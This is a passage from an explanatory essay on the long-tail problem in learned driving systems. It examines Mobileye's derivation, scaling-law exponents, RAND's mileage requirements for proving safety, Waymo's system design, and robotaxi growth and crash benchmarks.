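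They work this out for a small network with one hidden layer. In their artificial data, 90% of the examples are of one common type with two equally good answers, and a coin toss decides which answer the network sees. The other 10% are spread over many rare types, each with a single right answer. The network learns by stochastic gradient descent, which means that it adjusts its weights after each example or small batch. The derivation has four steps:

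1. A rare case with probability p appears about pT times in T training steps. Its answer never changes, so every appearance pushes the relevant weights the same way. The signal therefore grows as pT.
2. The common examples push at random in both directions. Random pushes don't cancel exactly, and after T of them the typical remainder is √T. (Someone who takes 10,000 steps to the left or right at random typically ends up about 100 steps from the start.) If the input has d dimensions, only about 1/√d of each push falls in the direction that matters for this rare case. The noise therefore grows as √(T/d).
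3. Dividing signal by noise gives pT ÷ √(T/d) = p√(Td).
4. The network learns the case reliably once this ratio reaches about 1, which takes about T = 1/(d p²) steps.

Suppose d is 100 and the case turns up once in a million examples. The formula then requires 10 billion steps, during which the network sees the case 10,000 times. A case ten times rarer requires a trillion steps, and the network has to see it 100,000 times. So rarer cases take longer to turn up, and the network also needs more examples of each.

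To cover the whole tail, the derivation ranks the rare cases from most to least common and assumes that the probability of the i-th case is proportional to 1/i^β. This is a Zipf distribution, and a smaller β means a heavier tail. If the network has learned every case more common than the i-th, its remaining error, ε, is the combined probability of the cases it hasn't learned, which shrinks in proportion to i^(1−β). The probability of the i-th case is therefore proportional to ε^(β/(β−1)). Substituting this for p in 1/(d p²) shows that the number of steps grows as (1/ε) to the power 2β/(β−1).

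Halving the error takes 2⁴ = 16 times as much data when β = 2, and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much when β = 1.25.

Noise causes only part of this. A learner that mastered every case the first time it saw it, but learned nothing from it about other cases, would need only about 1/p steps for a case of probability p, which cuts the powers in half. Halving its error would still take 4 times the data at β = 2, and 32 times at β = 1.25, because each new case has to appear in the data before the learner can master it.

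### What the derivation assumes

The result applies to a network that learns by copying recorded choices, from examples that appear as often as they do in nature. The derivation also treats the rare cases as unrelated. The right answer for each one can be picked at random, so nothing the network learns about one case can help it with another. In traffic, however, rare cases can share an answer. An overturned trailer, a fallen tree and a stray mattress look different, but braking is usually a sensible response to all of them. Marcus and his opponents disagree about how much a network can carry over from one such case to the next, and the derivation assumes that it carries over nothing.

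The quadratic penalty also applies only to cases rarer than about one in d. For more common cases, the formula requires less than one appearance, so the case only has to appear at all. In practice d may be large, which would limit the penalty to very rare cases. The paper conjectures that deep networks would do even worse than the small network it studies, but doesn't prove it.

They also say the problem creates "fundamental information-theoretic limits", which is a stronger claim than their derivation supports. An information-theoretic limit would apply to every way of learning from the data. In their construction, each rare case has one fixed answer, so a single example contains all the information about it. The noise comes from the way stochastic gradient descent mixes that example with millions of others.

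Experiments with simulated driving give the pessimists some support. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports that more data steadily improved how well a network matched recorded human paths. But when the network drove in a simulator, where its actions affected what happened next, more data improved its driving only up to a point. Yet the paper also reports that, with enough data, such systems could generalise to new combinations of things, which the Mobileye construction rules out.

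*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that an imitation-trained model's performance approached a plateau after about 20,000 scenes. Model size may partly explain such a plateau, since *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that larger models improved faster once data was plentiful. These results concern imitation learning and average performance in simulation, so they are weak evidence about how a commercial robotaxi handles a one-in-a-million scene.

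### Showing the network more rare cases

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua have a commercial reason to stress the limits of plain imitation, because Mobileye promotes an alternative. That doesn't make their algebra wrong, but the alternative shows how much their argument depends on leaving rare cases rare in the training data.

Engineers can oversample a rare case, which means giving it a larger share of the training data than it has on the road. The number of steps needed is proportional to 1/p², so multiplying the case's share p by 1,000 divides the steps by a million. In the example with d = 100, a one-in-a-million case becomes a one-in-a-thousand case, and the number of steps needed falls from 10 billion to 10,000.

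There is also a safety reason to oversample dangerous scenes. Standard training minimises the average error and counts every example equally. But safety engineers usually define risk as how often something happens multiplied by how severe it is, as Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*. Oversampling is one way to make training account for severity.

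Showing rare cases more often in training has drawbacks. If engineers raise a thousand different one-in-a-million cases to one in a thousand each, those cases fill the entire training set and leave no room for ordinary driving. A network trained on too many clips of pedestrians leaping into the road may also overestimate how often this happens, which would make the car brake too often. Showing a network the same clip a thousand times is also much less useful than showing it a thousand variations. The Mobileye model doesn't capture this difference, because it treats every appearance of a rare case as identical.

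The largest limitation is that somebody has to identify the case first. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes Mobileye's tool for this, an AI agent called Meteor. When the driving model makes a mistake, Meteor proposes a general description of what went wrong, for example that the model overlooks pedestrians whose legs are hidden. It searches a database of recordings for similar scenes, checks whether the model fails on those too, and if so adds them to the training data. If there aren't enough real recordings, it generates artificial video. The aim is to reduce the error on the worst type of scene, whereas ordinary training reduces the average error over all scenes. The essay gives no figures for how much safer this makes a car.

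The Meteor paper describes the tail as "enumerable once you have the right semantic tools". This is probably too optimistic. Meteor starts from failures in the training set, so it can't start from a case that has left no trace there. Some cases are also new to the world. Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024), in *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, mention electric scooters, which were an edge case when they first appeared and are now common. They recommend asking experts to imagine situations that no dataset contains. This helps, as do simulation and recordings from large fleets, but nobody can be sure that these methods have covered every case.

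### Is the Chinchilla exponent really below 0.1?

The Mobileye essay supports its theory with "the Chinchilla law" for language models, according to which error supposedly falls as T^(−α), where T is the amount of data and α is less than 0.1. With α = 0.1, cutting the error from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 would take 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ times more data, which no company could ever collect.

But the figure seems to come from a different paper. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found a data exponent of about 0.095. Chinchilla is a later model. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained it to test their finding that a model's size and its training text should grow in equal proportion. They also fitted a different formula to the losses of more than 400 smaller models:

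L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of weights in the model and D is the amount of training text. β here is the data exponent, not the tail exponent above. E is a floor on the loss, because no model can predict text perfectly. Their data exponent was about 0.28. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and estimated 0.366 from reconstructed data. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to another collection of text and got 0.353.

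These differences matter enormously when someone extrapolates this far:

| Source of the exponent | Data exponent | Data to halve the loss | Data to cut it a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua | 0.1 | 1,024 times | 10²⁰ times |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.095 | About 1,500 times | 10²¹ times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.285 | About 11 times | 10⁷ times |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.353 | About 7 times | About 460,000 times |
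| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.366 | About 7 times | About 300,000 times |

With the real Chinchilla exponent, the essay's figure of 10²⁰ times more data falls to about 10⁷, which is ten trillion times smaller but still a large increase.

In fairness to Mobileye, the exponents in the table describe different quantities. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the whole loss, with no floor, while the Chinchilla exponent applies only to the part of the loss that more data can remove. If a model is so large that its size no longer matters, doubling its training text from 100 billion to 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) cuts the removable part by 18% but the whole loss by less than 3%, according to the Chinchilla formula. Progress therefore looks very slow when measured by the whole loss. But the whole loss can't fall a hundredfold, because it can't go below the floor, so the calculation doesn't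 work for either the whole loss or the removable part.

Extrapolating either curve that far would be unwise anyway. Kaplan and colleagues varied the amount of data over only two or three orders of magnitude, and they expected the trend to flatten eventually. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats scaling laws as local descriptions of experiments, not universal theorems.

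As a result, the essay's choice of tail exponent looks less well supported. In the companion essay, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua note that β = 1.25 gives a learning rate of exactly 0.1, "the empirical ballpark". If the rate to match is 0.28, the same formula gives β of about 2.3, a much lighter tail. Neither essay measures β for driving.

It's also uncertain whether rare cases are why language models improve slowly. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes the idea that the power laws come from power laws in the data as a popular suggestion, but treats the question as open. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts the data exponent from how quickly links between words weaken with distance and how much a longer context helps predict the next word. Its predictions, which don't rely on noise from common examples, matched small models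 trained on Wikipedia text.

### Why language-model loss is not a crash rate

We could infer little about crashes even from a correct exponent for text. A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over a large amount of text. Where a sentence could continue with either "tea" or "coffee", even a perfect model will often give the actual word only half the probability, so the loss has a floor above zero. Besiroglu and colleagues report that floor as 1.69 in the original Chinchilla fit, which is about as much uncertainty as a choice between five equally likely tokens.

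A crash rate has no floor of this kind. A car that turns left where the recorded driver turned right has a high loss at that moment, but it hasn't hit anyone. Another car might copy human drivers almost perfectly for a million miles and then fail to recognise someone lying in the road, which would barely change its average loss. The crash rate could therefore fall much faster or much more slowly than the loss, so engineers have to measure it separately.

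### Proving that a car is safe

Measuring a crash rate is a different problem from learning to avoid crashes. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers.

Let F be the probability of a fatal failure in any one mile. The probability of driving a mile without one is 1 − F, and the probability of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. Now suppose that the cars have driven n miles and nobody has died. To claim with 95% confidence that their death rate is below F, the developer needs n to be large enough that cars with a death rate of F would have got this far without a death only 5% of the time:

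(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − F)

US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so F, the death rate per mile, is 0.0000000109. The numerator is about −3.0 and the denominator is almost exactly −F, which gives n ≈ 3/F, or 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

This assumes no deaths during the test. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, instead of just showing that it is below a limit, would require about 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Injuries are more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to make the corresponding claim.

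In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a safety engineers' mailing list, Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini, who says the calculation assumes that the car and the way people use it stay the same. Strictly speaking, every software update or new city begins a new test, although engineers can reasonably argue that some earlier evidence still counts. Strigini accepts RAND's conclusion when the only evidence is miles driven without an accident, but developers can shorten the wait by using other evidence, such as less serious crashes and simulation.

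The formula doesn't depend on how the car works. A car that followed hand-written rules, or Marcus's hybrid of rules and learning, would need the same 275 million miles, so none of this is a weakness specific to deep learning.

### What the mathematics supports

The Mobileye formulas predict that error keeps falling as long as new data arrives, but slowly. Whether it falls fast enough depends heavily on the tail. At β = 2, cutting the error to a tenth takes 10,000 times the data, which a company might collect as it grows from a few test cars to a large fleet. At β = 1.25, it takes 10 billion times the data, which no fleet will ever collect. Without a measurement of β for driving, a company can't use the formulas to work out which of these situations it is in.

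Liu and Feng suggest that engineers could also speed up progress by training on more rare events, building models that generalise and reason better, and making dangerous situations less common. They note that people learn to drive in under 100 hours, but only because they bring so much other knowledge to the task. Liu and Feng think that models trained on large amounts of text and images might supply some of that knowledge, although such models also produce false information.

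Limiting a car's operating domain also helps. A car that never drives in snow doesn't need to learn the rare situations that arise only in snow. This reduces the number of rare cases the network has to handle, though it doesn't make the network any better at learning.

The mathematics therefore partly supports the claim that reliable self-driving will come late, especially for a company that simply records ordinary driving and trains a network to copy it. To establish his stronger claim, that present methods will never be enough, Marcus also has to show that networks generalize too little from the cases in their training data to new ones, however engineers choose the data. His even-number experiment shows this for one tiny network, but whether it is true for cars is an empirical question.

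## How did Waymo take the driver out of the car?

Waymo removed the driver by combining large neural networks with lidar, detailed maps, a restricted operating domain and a separate check on every path the networks propose. To prepare the networks for rare situations, it finds examples in the fleet's recordings and creates more in simulation.

Most public information about the system comes from Waymo, mainly from two blog posts. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, from December 2025, describes the design. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, written by Waymo vice president Srikanth Thirumalai in August 2026, explains the reasons for the design. Neither post includes an experiment in which Waymo removed one part and measured how much worse the cars drove, so it's hard to judge how much each part contributes.

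### Sensors, maps and limits

Cameras read road signs and the colours of traffic lights. Lidar measures the shape and distance of objects, and works just as well in the dark. Radar gives a coarser picture, but it tracks speed and keeps working in fog and heavy rain. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, said on the podcast Cheeky Pint in 2026 that the software combines all the readings into one estimate, rather than forming a separate view of the street from each sensor and then comparing them.

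Dolgov gave an example from San Francisco. A bus had stopped partly in the way of a Waymo car, and as the car edged around it, the software detected a pedestrian on the far side. The car slowed and swung wider, and the pedestrian then walked out. Dolgov at first suspected a coincidence, because none of the sensors can see through a bus. But lidar pulses had passed underneath and returned faint reflections of moving feet, from which the network inferred that a person was there and predicted where they would go. This is a single success chosen by the company's chief, but it shows how hard it is to credit the sensors or the learning alone. A camera would have had no such signal, and a programmer would probably not have thought to write a rule for it.

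Waymo maps streets in high definition before it carries passengers on them. The car uses the map as one more input, like a driver's memory of a road, and can spend its computing power on what has changed, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. In *Waymo cars coming to London*, a contributor to a safety engineers' mailing list was sure that Google's two decades of mapping matter a great deal to Waymo, but admitted they didn't know this for a fact.

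Waymo also chooses where and when its cars drive. Dolgov defines the operating domain mainly by conditions, such as freeways, snow, fog and dense traffic, and then asks which cities fit. Some conditions require more than better AI. For winter weather, Waymo has to heat and clean the sensors and improve the car's control on slippery roads. Before using its San Francisco software in London, Waymo would have to collect data there, adapt the system and validate it again. Dolgov nevertheless saw no gap in the core technology. He may be right, but he had an interest in saying so because he led a company that was about to expand.

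### From many small networks to a few large ones

Google's early cars used older kinds of machine learning, in which engineers decided by hand which features of an image mattered. In *Building the World's Most Trusted Driver* (George and Dolgov, 2024), an interview with the investor David George, Dolgov describes how the cars came to rely more on neural networks. Around 2012, convolutional networks, which suit images, made the cars much better at recognising objects. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, arrived in 2017. They are good at predicting sequences of words, and the movements of people and cars are sequences too, so Waymo could use them to predict what other road users would do and to plan the car's own path. In 2018, Cruise still left that planning mainly to programmers' rules.

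The driverless service that Waymo opened in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, in 2020 still ran on many small models. For the next generation, Waymo gathered data from across the United States, built the software around large networks, and took on the hardest parts of San Francisco and Phoenix. The timing suggests that learning was the deciding factor, although Waymo changed the hardware and the data at the same time.

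When a driving system is built from small separate models, engineers choose what information each model passes to the next, such as each vehicle's type, speed and turn signal. If they leave out something useful, the next model never receives it. Waymo's models now learn much of what to pass on during training. When the planned path is wrong, the error signal travels back from the planner into the networks that interpret the sensors, and the computer adjusts the weights in all of them.

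Engineers call this end-to-end training. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov points out that it doesn't require a single undivided network, in an interview quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. The article, published a week after Waymo's December post, concludes that the popular picture of Waymo as a clunky collection of hand-written rules is false or at least greatly exaggerated. The rumour that Marcus passed on in 2023, about rules for each small stretch of road, is therefore a poor guide to how the current cars work.

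Waymo kept some categories that people chose. Its networks produce explicit lists of objects and road features alongside the learned signals, and other software can check these lists.

### How the car chooses a path

All this relies on what Waymo calls its foundation model, a large network that engineers train on broad data and then adapt to several jobs. Its fast pathway turns camera, lidar and radar readings into objects and learned signals. Its slow pathway is a vision-language model, which handles images as well as text. Waymo trained it using Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, and fine-tuned it on driving data. The world decoder uses the output of both pathways to predict what other road users will do and propose a path.

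The slow pathway is for scenes that the driving data barely covers. Waymo's example is a burning vehicle on the road ahead. The lane beside it may be clear, so a system that only looked for free space might drive past the flames. The vision-language model can signal that the car should turn around or take another route. Thirumalai's example is a police officer directing traffic by hand at a collision. Marcus used a similar scene to argue against deep learning in his 2022 essay for Nautilus. A Tesla on "Full Self Driving" met a person holding up a stop sign in the middle of the road and failed to recognise them.

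Liu and Feng had hoped models of this kind could supply background knowledge, and Waymo evidently thinks they can, though neither post has figures for how often the slow pathway's hints are right. Thirumalai says such models are too slow to control a car in real time and too poor at judging positions to drive on their own.

Waymo's full-size networks are too big to run in a car, so the company uses them as "teachers" and trains smaller "student" models to reproduce what they do, a process called distillation. Dolgov said in 2024 that this works much better than training a small model from scratch. It also eases the shortage of onboard computing power that made crowded streets difficult for earlier robotaxis.

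Before the car follows a path, a separate validation layer checks it against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks it if it breaks one of them or risks a collision. This comes close to Marcus's "don't run into big things". But Waymo says the layer is AI-based and uses techniques from reinforcement learning and generative AI, so it is more than a list of written rules. The layer also isn't fully independent, because the world decoder that proposes the path also produces signals for validating it. If the networks that interpret the sensors missed an object, the check might miss it too.

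### How Waymo finds and makes rare cases

The Mobileye derivation assumes that a network is trained only by imitation and that rare cases stay rare in the training data, and Waymo has moved away from both conditions. Dolgov says imitation is not enough and the network also needs reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions in a simulator and is rewarded or penalized for the results.

The simulated traffic has to react to the car. In a replay of a recording, the driver behind carries on as recorded even if the car brakes hard. In a closed-loop simulation, models of other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians respond to what the car does. By August 2024 Waymo had driven tens of billions of miles in simulation, compared with about 15 million driverless miles on real roads.

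In February 2026, Waymo (2026) announced a new simulator, the Waymo World Model. A world model is a network that generates a scene and how it changes over time. Waymo built this one on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that had learned from a very large and varied set of videos, and trained it further to produce lidar readings as well as camera images. Engineers can control it in several ways:

- They can change what the simulated car does, for instance to find out whether it could safely have gone ahead where it actually gave way.
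- They can rearrange the road, the traffic lights and the other road users.
- They can describe the weather, the time of day or an entire scene in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and snow on the Golden Gate Bridge.

The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have picked up.

Dolgov was already describing purely synthetic scenes in 2024, so the claim in Ars Technica's *Waymo leverages Genie 3 to create a world model for self-driving cars* (2026) that the industry relied entirely on data from real cars until recently can't be right about Waymo. The advance with Genie 3 is that a model trained on general video can supply situations the fleet has never recorded, which was the gap in Mobileye's Meteor.

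But the simulator is a learned model, and its training data has gaps too. If it incorrectly simulates how lidar pulses reflect off flood water, the driving network will learn to handle floods that differ from real ones. Dolgov also said in 2024 that Waymo has to know how often an invented scene would occur, because otherwise it's unclear what to do with the result. That frequency would be hard to estimate for a scene with an elephant.

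Another network, the critic, examines the millions of miles that the fleet drives each week and flags bad behaviour, from breaches of traffic law to uncomfortable braking. Thirumalai argues that without a good critic, the driving software would risk "grading its own homework". Some of that risk remains, because Waymo derives the driver, the simulator and the critic from the same foundation model, and all three could miss a kind of hazard that this model represents badly. Waymo gets some evidence from outside these systems through feedback from passengers and the public, and review by engineers.

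### A wrong-way car in the training loop

One of Waymo's simulations shows its software avoiding a car that is coming the wrong way. It begins by following a real event, then switches to images and lidar readings that the world model generates. Waymo hasn't set out everything it did with that event, but its general description implies that a similar one would go through these steps:

1. A Waymo car meets a wrong-way driver and records the encounter. Suppose it avoids a crash but brakes later than it should have.
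2. The critic flags the late braking, and automatic labelling software identifies what was in the scene.
3. Waymo generates better responses, such as slowing sooner and moving aside, and adds them to the training data.
4. Engineers use the simulator to turn the encounter into thousands of variations. The other car might be going faster, or the street might be dark, or a cyclist might be blocking the way out.
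5. The driving network practises on these variations, with rewards for safe responses and penalties for dangerous ones.
6. Waymo tests the revised software in simulation, where the critic checks that the fault has gone. The company then releases it to the fleet if its safety review finds no unreasonable risk.

This is oversampling that uses variations instead of repeated clips. It also lets Waymo learn from its own cars' mistakes. The company used to depend heavily on recordings of human driving, but it now has far more miles of driverless driving. Still, practice with wrong-way cars will help with a runaway trailer only if the network generalises from one to the other, and Waymo can test this only in scenes it has recorded or thought to create.

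### The dispute over end-to-end systems

Tesla, Wayve and Waabi want to rely more on a single network. Tesla's Cybercab has eight cameras and no lidar or radar, according to Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, says the company gave up its modular software because human values were hard to put into code. One of his examples, in Briefly's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, is deciding whether to drive around a puddle.

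The British company Wayve trains one foundation model for the whole driving task and argues that the model adapts more easily to new cities. It has driven in 506 cities without a high-definition map, according to Weights and Biases' *Uber, Nissan, and Mercedes Chose This Self-Driving Startup* (2026). This is good evidence that a car can get around an unfamiliar city without such a map, but the count doesn't measure how often the system would crash with nobody ready to take over. Waabi uses a single end-to-end model for both trucks and robotaxis.

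Waymo has tried something similar. *EMMA* (2024) describes a research model, built on Gemini, that turned camera images directly into a planned path and matched or beat other systems on several benchmarks. Dolgov says that a model of this kind drives "pretty darn well" in normal conditions but is orders of magnitude away from what a car needs to drive without a human. In August 2026, Thirumalai said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that pure end-to-end systems cannot meet Waymo's safety bar at the scale it operates.

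Waymo has an interest in saying so. Axios points out that the safety standards Waymo wants regulators and the industry to adopt would favour the company with the longest record and the most driverless data. The August post includes no failure rates for the pure systems that Waymo tried, and a camera-based research model from 2024 may be much worse than what a rival can build in 2026. But Dolgov was already making the same argument in 2024, and Waymo would presumably save money if it could safely drop its lidar and maps.

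Thirumalai calls a pure end-to-end system a "black box", which exaggerates the contrast with Waymo's system, because the inner workings of Waymo's networks are also hard to read. The practical difference is that Waymo's engineers can inspect a stage in the middle. If they know there was a cyclist in a scene, they can check whether the software's list of objects includes one. According to Understanding AI, Waymo's system would be very similar to Tesla's and Wayve's without its fast pathway.

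Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, had already accepted part of Waymo's argument. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, he says that a developer can't just add data and hope the hallucinations (outputs with no basis in what the sensors detected) go away. He wants a system that is safe by design but still learns end to end. Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", and Understanding AI expects the company to need more such additions before it can sell its technology. Waabi disputes that end-to-end systems must be opaque and calls its own "fully interpretable".

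Tesla's supporters argue that its software is about to generalise and will then quickly overtake Waymo. Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* finds no clear evidence of this, and reports that a year into its robotaxi programme, Tesla had confirmed only 380,000 unsupervised miles. That is about a tenth of the injury-free distance that Kalra and Paddock's formula requires for a comparison with human drivers, and too little to show whether Tesla's method works.

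### Does Waymo count as deep learning?

Waymo is strong evidence against the critics if its success came from deep learning, but they can fairly claim some of the credit if it came from everything around the networks, because Marcus wants a hybrid of networks and rules. In 2018 he asked engineers to treat deep learning as "one tool among many", according to MIT Technology Review's *The case against deep learning hype* (2018).

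Most parts of Waymo's system are themselves mixtures:

| Part | What it learns from data | What people specify |
|---|---|---|
| Fast pathway | How to interpret the sensors and what to pass on | Some categories, such as objects and road features |
| Slow pathway | General knowledge from Gemini, plus driving data | The driving tasks it trains on |
| World decoder | Predictions and the proposed path | Part of the form its output takes |
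| Maps | AI keeps them up to date | The decision to rely on them |
| Validation layer | Some of its judgement | Physical limits and traffic laws |
| Simulator and critic | How scenes unfold and what bad driving looks like | Many of the scenes and the standards for good driving |
| Operating domain | Nothing directly | Where and when the cars may drive |

Waymo's history favours the deep learning side of the argument. Over about 15 years, the company replaced hand-built parts with learned ones, first in recognising objects and later in prediction and planning. It moved into difficult cities after making large neural networks the core of its system. If handling rare situations depended mainly on hand-written knowledge, Waymo should have needed more of it as the streets got harder.

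Critics can point out that Waymo doesn't let the networks drive alone. It checks their paths against explicit constraints, and its executives say that a pure network fails in rare cases. Marcus complained in Communications of the ACM in 2023 that safety in these cars depended "too much on the vagaries of data, and not enough on reasoning". A layer that can reject a network's plan because it breaks a traffic law is a reasonable response to that complaint.

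Some of what Waymo uses besides neural networks doesn't support Marcus, though. Lidar is a sensor that a pure neural network could also use. A restricted operating domain makes the problem smaller without adding any reasoning. That restriction, like Waymo's testing and constant updates, is closer to what Cummings recommends, although she wants regulators to set the limits.

Waymo's system fits Marcus's proposal least well in unusual scenes. He wanted abstract rules to take over where learned experience runs out. Waymo instead applies explicit constraints against collisions and traffic violations on every trip, and uses a network trained with Gemini to interpret unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle. Gemini came out of the enthusiasm for language models, which Marcus had accused of diverting money from research.

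Waymo's system counts as deep learning because learned networks interpret the street and propose the path. Its success so far is evidence that networks can generalise well enough to drive in many cities when engineers choose the training cases and guard against the remaining mistakes. We can't infer from this that a network trained on enough data would be safe without those precautions. The best evidence for that would be a pure end-to-end fleet with a safety record as long as Waymo's, or Waymo removing its maps and validation layer with no increase in crashes.

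## How far have robotaxis spread, and how safe are they?

By the spring of 2026, Waymo was providing more than half a million paid driverless rides a week, though growth slowed during the year. By Waymo's own count, its driverless cars have had about 95% fewer serious-injury crashes per mile than human drivers on ordinary city streets. That figure is based on only three serious crashes, but an independent study also found that Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers do.

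### Growth since August 2023

Waymo had little driverless experience when California approved round-the-clock paid service across San Francisco in August 2023. It had announced its first million driverless miles only that February (Waymo, 2023).

| By the end of | Waymo's total driverless miles |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | 7.1 million |
| June 2024 | 22 million |
| September 2025 | 127 million |
| December 2025 | 170.7 million |
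| March 2026 | 220.6 million |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million |

These totals all come from Waymo, including the 22 million miles in Waymo (2024) and the 127 million quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). According to the trade group NetChoice, Waymo provided over 500,000 paid rides a week in 2026, ten times as many as two years earlier.

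Waymo also expanded to Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. On 1 September 2026 it launched in Tampa, San Diego and Denver, bringing its total to 13 metropolitan areas, according to *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026). The Star counted 15 that summer, but it was counting cities, which may explain the difference. In late October, Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles across Los Angeles, the Bay Area, San Diego, Nashville and Orlando, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026). It also plans to launch in Germany, starting with mapping and specialist drivers at the wheel (*US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany*, Digital Journal, 2026).

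### Has growth flattened?

Waymo was already claiming 500,000 weekly rides in the spring of 2026, and NetChoice was still using that figure after Waymo's June safety update. A company may not update such a figure as its business grows, so California's monthly data are better evidence of growth. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about 330,000 rides a week in the state in April, 315,000 in June, 288,000 in July and August, and a record 357,000 in September, which was only 8% above April.

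Growth in mileage has also slowed. Waymo's cars drove about 44 million miles in Phoenix, the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Austin combined in the last quarter of 2025, 45 million in the first quarter of 2026 and 47 million in the second. Growth in these established markets had fallen to a few per cent a quarter, and most growth beyond that had to come from new cities.

One cause was probably a pause in freeway driving, which lasted more than two months and ended in late July. Without freeways, longer trips become slow and fewer people want them. California trips got longer again once freeway driving began to resume. But growth in the state was already slowing in the first quarter, before the pause.

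Demand may be another cause. In the third quarter, Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their California miles without a passenger, up from 41.1% in the second. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, though Waymo may have driven some of those miles to prepare for service in new areas.

Waymo aims to provide a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026. California provided about two thirds of its rides in the spring. If that was still true in September, the national total was about 540,000 a week, and somewhat higher if the new cities had raised their share. Herger poses his headline figure of 4 million trips a month, or about 920,000 a week, as a question, and Waymo doesn't publish the fleet sizes needed to check it. With about 4,000 cars, that figure would require about 33 rides per car per day, compared with about 18 at 500,000 rides a week.

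At 18 rides per car per day, Waymo would need about 8,000 cars to reach a million rides a week. It reportedly wants 8,000 by the end of the year and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. In late October, it had only about 4,000. It would have to double its fleet in ten weeks and immediately find passengers for the new cars, so it will probably miss the target. That would be another bad forecast, but a much less damaging one than GM's promise for 2019, because Waymo already has the driverless service that GM had promised.

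### The other operators

Some of Waymo's rivals still put staff in their cars. Tesla has run some robotaxis with only passengers aboard and others with a safety monitor or driver. After a year, it had confirmed 380,000 unsupervised miles, fewer than Waymo drives in a day. Waymo (2026) reported that its fleet drives over 4 million miles a week. Amazon's Zoox carries the public without staff aboard, in a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals.

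Baidu's Apollo Go, in China, is the closest to Waymo in size. Baidu reported more than 250,000 weekly rides without staff aboard at the end of October 2025. Pony.ai and WeRide also run paid services without staff aboard in some Chinese cities, as does WeRide in Abu Dhabi. Each company had roughly a thousand robotaxis around the end of 2025, some of which still carried safety staff.

Several companies have removed the driver from their cars, using different software, but the evidence on safety is much narrower. US companies must report crashes to NHTSA but don't have to report how far their cars drive, and only Waymo volunteers full figures, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026). Without the mileage, outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates.

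Waymo's safety record doesn't show that other companies' robotaxis are as safe. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless cars in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers, and found that Waymo had fewer crashes per mile and Cruise had far more. Each company had driven only about a million miles or less, but the gap between them was large, and both used neural networks in the same city.

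### How the human benchmark works

To say that Waymo has 95% fewer serious crashes, someone has to estimate how many a human driver would have had over the same distance on similar streets. Waymo builds this benchmark in four steps:

1. It takes police-reported crashes and total miles driven from public data for the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways.
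2. It counts vehicles in crashes instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting crashes would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.
3. It corrects for injury crashes that drivers never report. NHTSA's estimate is that 32% go unreported, which raises the injury benchmark by nearly half. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments.
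4. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. These tend to be dense districts with more crashes.

For its own cars, Waymo uses the crash reports it has to file with NHTSA, and counts a crash whoever was at fault.

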